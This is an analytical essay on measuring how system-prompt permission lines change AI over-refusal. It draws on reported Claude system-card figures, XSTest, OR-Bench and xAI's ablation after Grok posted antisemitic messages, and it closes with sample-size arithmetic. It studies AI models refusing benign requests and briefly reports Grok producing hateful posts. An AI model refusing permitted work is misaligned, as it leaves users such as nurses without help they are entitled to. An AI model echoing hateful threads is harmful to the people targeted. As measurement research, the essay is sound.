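If nurses complain that an assistant won't discuss dangerous doses of paracetamol, the developer can add a permission line the same day and remove it the next if answers get worse. Retraining takes longer. The developer has to collect suitable examples, run the training, and repeat the safety tests, because changing the weights can unintentionally affect other subjects. When Xue and colleagues trained their model to refuse harmful requests, for example, using the wrong benign examples made it stop doing school maths.

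The prompt line is only a partial fix, because a hospital that builds on the same model through the API would still get the refusals, and the line works only if the model follows it. A developer has good reason to write the line now and also add the nurses' questions to the next model's training data, much as Anthropic dealt with "Certainly!"

Anthropic later deleted that line. But an obsolete permission can easily stay in a prompt, because someone who deletes it has to check that the refusals don't return.

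An obsolete permission can still do harm. Suppose retraining raises the hypothetical model's *d′* from 2.4 to 4, and a permission line still shifts its criterion from 0.30 to 0.55. Refusals of safe requests would fall from about 1.1% to 0.5%, and refusals of unsafe ones from about 96% to 93%. For each percentage point by which the line reduced wrongful refusals, it would reduce warranted ones by more than five points, compared with fewer than three before retraining.

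## Measuring refusals with and without the prompt

An ablation of a permission line compares three setups: the bare model, the model with its full system prompt, and the model with that prompt minus the line. Each setup gets the same benign requests, to measure how often it over-refuses, and the same harmful requests, because a line that prevents unnecessary refusals may also prevent necessary ones.

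The table shows some invented results for 10,000 benign requests.

| Refusals by the bare model | With the full prompt | With the prompt minus the line | What the line probably does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 200 | Corrects a trained habit of refusing |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | Offsets other lines in the prompt |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | Nothing measurable on these requests |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | Adds refusals, contrary to its wording |

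In the first row, the model refuses as often without the line as it does with no prompt, so the line is probably offsetting a tendency to refuse that the model learned in training. In the second row, the model hardly ever refuses a benign request when it has no prompt. The rest of the prompt causes refusals, and the line offsets half of them.

The third result is harder to interpret. The line might be a leftover from an older model or a precaution, but the test might also have left out the topic the line covers. Permission to describe the signs of an overdose will look useless if none of the requests is about drugs. The fourth result is plausible because Qi and colleagues found that a prompt meant to reduce over-refusal increased it in two of three models.

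Two more setups would help interpret mixed results. A tester could give the bare model only the permission line, which should reduce refusals if the line corrects excessive refusal learned in training. The tester could also remove both the line and the prohibition it seems to balance. If the line only offsets that prohibition, refusals should then fall back towards the bare model's level.

A careful tester would also delete a sentence unrelated to refusals, such as the one about voice mode in Anthropic's November prompt for Opus 5. Models can react to trivial changes in their input, and this deletion shows how much the results change when the deleted sentence shouldn't matter.

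Anthropic has published results for the model with no system prompt and for the model with the full prompt, but not for the prompt with one permission line removed.

### Claude models with and without their prompts

For the Opus 5 system card of July 2026, Anthropic tested its models on a set of benign requests and a set of harmful ones, both covering the same 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian). It ran both sets over the API without a system prompt and again with the claude.ai prompt.

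| Model | Benign requests refused, API | Benign requests refused, claude.ai | Harmless response rate, API | Harmless response rate, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.65% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% | 97.46% | 98.79% |

All four models over-refused more often with the prompt than without it. Opus 5 refused about one in 1,100 benign requests without the prompt and about one in 210 with it. Both rates are low, but if they are typical, the prompt causes most of Opus 5's unnecessary refusals on claude.ai.

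On these requests, training had left Opus 5 with very little over-refusal for the permission lines to correct. This fits the counterweight reading but doesn't confirm it, because the prompt might have added just as few refusals without those lines.

Training could still contribute to the refusals that appear with the prompt, because it also affects how broadly a model applies a written prohibition. Another model might follow the same prompt without refusing additional benign requests.

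The idea that permission lines correct for excessive refusals learned in training is slightly more plausible for Sonnet 5. Without the system prompt, it refused 0.59% of benign requests, more than six times Opus 5's rate. But its rate on claude.ai, where the prompt is used, was 1.54%, so if the permission lines reduced refusals at all, the rest of the prompt more than offset the reduction.

The prompt made the models safer. Opus 5 gave harmful help with 3.66% of harmful requests without the prompt and 1.46% with it. For every 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests, the prompt prevented 22 harmful answers and caused about four unnecessary refusals. If users sent a hundred benign requests for every harmful one, the prompt would cause about 17 unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer it prevented.

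By Gupta and Tanwisuth's measures, adding the prompt made Opus 5 refuse more readily, lowering its criterion *c* from 0.67 to 0.21. Its discriminability, *d′*, barely changed, from 4.9 to 4.8. These figures assume that every harmless response to a harmful request is a refusal, which is only roughly true. The criterion fell for all four models, while *d′* rose slightly for two and fell for the other two.

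So Anthropic's prompts seem to have made Claude more likely to refuse without making it consistently better at choosing what to refuse. This is a little surprising, given how much detailed guidance the prompts contain. But *d′* is unstable at such low refusal rates. Fable 5's value depends heavily on whether the model refuses one or two benign requests in 10,000 without the prompt.

### Differences between subjects

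Anthropic also reports some results by subject. Opus 5's over-refusal rate on suicide and self-harm rose from 0.09% over the API to 0.45% on claude.ai, as one would expect from a prompt with many cautious lines on self-harm. The margins of error (0.09 and 0.34 points) are wide enough that the true increase could be much smaller. The rate rose only from 0.01% to 0.07% on disordered eating and from 0.15% to 0.19% on child safety, which could easily be chance.

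The difference went the other way for elections, where Opus 5 refused 0.17% of benign requests over the API and none on claude.ai. This difference is too small to show that the prompt helped, for instance by removing a trained reluctance. The test had only 300 benign requests, and Anthropic averages its API results over runs with and without "thinking", in which the model works through a request before answering, so 0.17% probably represents one refusal in 600 attempts. Even a model that refuses none of 300 requests could have a true refusal rate of up to about 1%.

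An average over 16 policy areas can also hide a problem in one of them. If each area had the same number of requests and all of Opus 5's refusals on claude.ai were in one area, it would refuse about 7.5% of benign requests there. A user who mostly asked about that subject would reasonably think the model refused too much. For the bare model, the figure would be about 1.4%.

Nothing suggests that the refusals are quite so concentrated. But the rates for self-harm, disordered eating and child safety are all below the overall 0.47%, so some other areas, whose rates Anthropic doesn't give, must be above it. A permission line written for one of those other areas could be correcting a real fault that barely affects the average.

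### What the tests leave out

These are Anthropic's own tests, and it decided which requests were benign and which answers were harmful. For example, the September system card for Fable 5.1 describes a test in which the model declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic counted this against the model, though it acknowledged that its grading is deliberately conservative and that many such answers actively discouraged drug use. A harm-reduction worker might consider that answer correct and a refusal mistaken. Some of what Anthropic records as a safety improvement could therefore be over-refusal by someone else's standard.

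Anthropic used a near-final version of the claude.ai prompt, so the 0.47% may not hold for the prompt it released in July, and is even less likely to hold for the revisions of 30 October and 9 November. The API figure for Opus 5 also combines runs with and without thinking, whereas the claude.ai figure comes only from runs with thinking, so thinking, rather than the prompt, might explain some of the difference.

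The benign tests consist of single requests. Anthropic also tests longer conversations, but in those a simulated user tries to steer the model towards harm. Over-refusal may well be worse late in an innocent conversation, because some prompt lines apply to everything that follows a warning sign. For example, a model might refuse to help a mother who mentions skipping meals and later asks about her son's calories, and a test of single requests wouldn't catch this.

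The over-refusal rate counts only outright refusals. If someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix and gets a lecture followed by two vague sentences, the response presumably counts as engaging with the request. But a user might find it as unhelpful as a refusal, and a permission line could easily be meant to prevent such responses.

Anthropic also looks for excessive caution outside its over-refusal tests. The Sonnet 5 system card discusses "wet blanket" responses as a separate category. For Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) had another model review about 4,100 simulated sessions for misleading behaviour, which included dodging questions on sensitive political or social topics or answering them too cautiously. Sonnet 5.5 did this about as often as Sonnet 5 and slightly more often than most recent Claude models. A model can therefore have a low refusal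 rate and still hedge a good deal.

There is also little sign that the benign set included many of the edgy, hypothetical, playful or uncomfortable requests that the "default stance" mentions. A nurse's sensitive question about a lethal dose differs from a request for a joke about a funeral, and a model might refuse one and not the other. Until somebody tests playful requests, we can't rule out that the bare model refuses them too often and that the stance corrects this.

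The tests probably don't cover lyrics either. The policy areas that Anthropic discusses include weapons, drugs, extremism and surveillance, and a parent's request for a blue hedgehog on a birthday banner doesn't fit any of them. Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate may therefore not include any refusals caused by its copyright rule.

Anthropic tested Claude Code, its programming assistant, on 61 sensitive but permitted security requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It ran each request ten times with the product's own system prompt. Opus 5 helped in 99.82% of the runs and Sonnet 5 in 91.55%. Anthropic had already acknowledged that Sonnet 5 over-refused more than Sonnet 4.6 in these tests. Sonnet 5's failure rate of about 8% is more than five times its over-refusal rate on claude.ai, so a rate from one product does not reliably predict the rate in another. Anthropic gives no comparable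 result without the Claude Code prompt, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

### Newer Claude models

The September results for Fable 5.1 avoid one of these problems, because the model always uses thinking, over the API and on claude.ai. Anthropic reports that the model refused 0% of benign requests without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. Its harmless response rate rose from 94.67% without the prompt to 99.53% with it, a much larger gain than Opus 5's. A difference in thinking can't explain either change, so the prompt probably does.

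Fable 5.1's prompt, unlike Opus 5's, lacks the default stance. It raised refusals by 0.34 points, while Opus 5's raised them by 0.38. If the stance greatly reduced over-refusal, one might expect the larger increase to come from Fable 5.1's prompt. The comparison is very rough because the models and the rest of their prompts also differ, but it doesn't support the idea that the stance has a large effect on this kind of request.

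The same system card revises the figures for Fable 5. Its reported harmless response rate on claude.ai rose from 98.51% in July to 99.54% in September, a much bigger change than the stated margins allow. Its over-refusal rate there rose from 0.49% to 0.59%. Anthropic attributes such changes in general to routine updates to the tests. But Fable 5's two API figures stayed the same, as did Opus 5's figures in both settings. A new version of Fable 5's system prompt would explain this better than updated tests.

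If that is right, the two system cards happen to compare two prompts on one model. The model gave about two-thirds fewer harmful answers with the later prompt than with the earlier one. Unnecessary refusals rose by only a tenth of a percentage point, which could be chance.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 rarely refused benign requests and refused none about disordered eating. It also reports that the model gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, refused 0.33% of legitimate election requests. Haiku 4.5 refused none, but the difference is within the margin of error.

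The political tests show more clearly that a system prompt can change how a model answers. They use 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing points of view, with answers graded by another Claude model. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of its answers over the API and 60.2% on claude.ai, where the prompt tells it to be even-handed. The prompt therefore had a large effect, but it explicitly asks the model to add something to its answers. The result doesn't show that a permission to answer would have as large an effect.

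Anthropic's refusal tests on the prompt did not include its classifiers, but changes to the classifiers can also affect users greatly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer classifier blocks with Fable 5.2, released in November, than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic claims that the safeguards are as robust as before.

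Some of those blocks were presumably warranted, so the figures don't measure over-refusal. But a biologist who finds Fable 5.2 more forthcoming than Fable 5.1 might look for a new permission line in the prompt when the cause is a change to the classifiers. Because of rerouting, the biologist might get a worse answer from another model instead of a refusal.

### XSTest and other independent tests

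Before developers regularly published over-refusal rates, researchers built their own tests. For *XSTest*, Röttger and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that a model might mistake for unsafe ones. Some used a violent word harmlessly, such as asking how to kill a Python process, and others asked about fictional harms or historical events. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts that resemble the safe ones.

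They tested Llama 2 with and without Meta's default system prompt, which told the model at length to be safe and avoid harmful content. With the prompt, the model fully refused 38% of the safe requests and partly refused another 21.6%. Without it, the model fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. Counting partial refusals therefore raises the total to 59.6% with the prompt and roughly doubles it, to 29.6%, without the prompt.

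Training and the system prompt both made Llama 2 refuse too much. Without the prompt, the model refused 35 of 250 safe requests, and adding the prompt led it to refuse another 60. A permission line in a Llama 2 product could therefore have been correcting for either one. Meta stopped using the prompt by default in August 2023 because of false refusals, removing the cautious text instead of adding a permission to balance it.

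The refusal rates without a system prompt, 14% for Llama 2 and 0.09% for Opus 5, come from different requests, so they don't show exactly how much models have improved. XSTest's prompts were public, and later developers could train on them or on similar requests. A later model's good score on XSTest is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on new requests.

Later tests are bigger. *OR-Bench*, by Cui and colleagues (2024), has 80,000 prompts written by language models, including about 1,000 that are especially hard. It also has a separate set of 600 harmful prompts. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. This resembles what happened when Anthropic added its prompts to Claude, although *OR-Bench* compares different models rather than two setups of one model.

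FalseReject's test prompts provide another independent measure. None of these tests isolates the effect of a single line in a chat product's system prompt. A researcher could use their prompts to do that, but would have to recheck whether the product's rules allow each request. For example, a request for full song lyrics is harmless to most people but forbidden on claude.ai.

### xAI's test of single instructions

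The developer xAI has removed individual prompt lines to see what changed, though it wasn't investigating over-refusal. After Grok posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025, xAI apologised and said that an update to code separate from the language model had introduced outdated instructions and had been live for 16 hours. Staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find which instructions were responsible.

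xAI identified three problematic lines in Grok's system prompt. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, the instruction about tone made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. None of the three lines mentioned refusals, but together they evidently led Grok to answer some posts it should have refused.

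The first instruction is easy to confuse with a similar line in xAI's published prompt. In that line, xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. xAI deleted the line on 8 July, but it wasn't among the three lines that xAI blamed. The deletion may have been a precaution, and it doesn't show that xAI had found the line harmful.

xAI's account is useful evidence that a short line about manner can change what a model is willing to say. However, the company didn't publish its test requests, the number of runs, or how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. It also had an obvious interest in blaming some outdated text instead of the model. A better-trained model might have kept to its limits with the same three instructions.

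The account also leaves it unclear whether each line was harmful alone or only in combination. If Grok produced hateful posts only when all three lines were present, removing any one would have stopped the posts, and each would have looked like the cause. Permission lines could also interact. If either of two permission lines is enough to keep refusals down, removing just one might change nothing, and a tester who removed each in turn could wrongly conclude that neither is needed.

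### How many requests a single-line test needs

Grok's posts were so bad that a few runs might have been enough to show a difference, but current Claude models over-refuse so rarely that a small test would almost certainly miss a change.

Suppose Opus 5 refuses 0.47% of benign requests with its full prompt, and removing one permission line would double this to 0.94%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the line has no effect. When each setup gets its own requests, the standard approximation for the number needed in each is

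*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is 0.0047 and *p*₂ is 0.0094. The result is about 5,000 requests for each setup. The tester would expect about 24 refusals with the line and 47 without it.

At the same rates, the 250 safe prompts in XSTest would produce about one refusal with the line and two without it, and chance could easily reverse that result. XSTest was large enough to show a difference for Llama 2 only because Llama 2 refused so many of the safe prompts.

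Detecting smaller effects takes far bigger tests. If removing the line raised the rate only from 0.47% to 0.57%, the tester would need about 81,000 requests for each setup. An effect this small could still matter to a company with many millions of users, but an outsider is unlikely to detect it.

Sending the same requests to both setups can reduce the number of requests needed, because the tester can focus on those that the model refuses in one setup and answers in the other. In the best case, where removing the line only adds refusals, about 1,700 requests would be enough to detect the doubling. But a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next with the same prompt, so some differences would be due to chance, and the tester would need more requests.

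A tester could also choose requests that the model is more likely to refuse. If it refused 20% of them with the line and 30% without, about 290 requests for each setup would be enough to detect the difference. Choosing requests this way would also help cover the playful and uncomfortable ones that Anthropic's tests may lack. The results would show whether the line works but not how often ordinary users benefit from it.

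Testing only requests that the model refused without the line can make the line seem to reduce refusals when it has no effect. Because the model refused those requests partly by chance, it would answer some of them on a second try even without the line. The tester should therefore choose the requests in one set of runs, then measure refusals with and without the line in new runs.

Grading errors also matter when refusals are this rare. A grader that mistakes one answer in 200 for a refusal would roughly double a true rate of 0.47%, and the false refusals would make a real difference harder to see. A person should read every response that an automatic grader marks as a refusal. With 5,000 requests for each setup, that would mean checking only a few dozen genuine refusals, plus the grader's mistakes. The tester could also have people compare a sample of the answers for lectures and vagueness,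 since the line might improve answers without changing the number of refusals.

The tester also needs a set of harmful requests to measure whether the permission leads to more harmful responses. To detect a fall in the harmless response rate from 98.54% to 98.04%, the tester would need about 10,500 harmful requests for each setup. An outsider who sent that many over the API might well have their account suspended before finishing the test.

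Anthropic is much better placed to run this test. It could repeat its over-refusal test with the default stance deleted from the prompt. If the margin of 0.08 points on Opus 5's over-refusal rate is an ordinary 95% margin, it implies about 28,000 responses on claude.ai. Many were probably translations or repeats of the same request, but a test of that size should still detect a doubling of the rate fairly easily.
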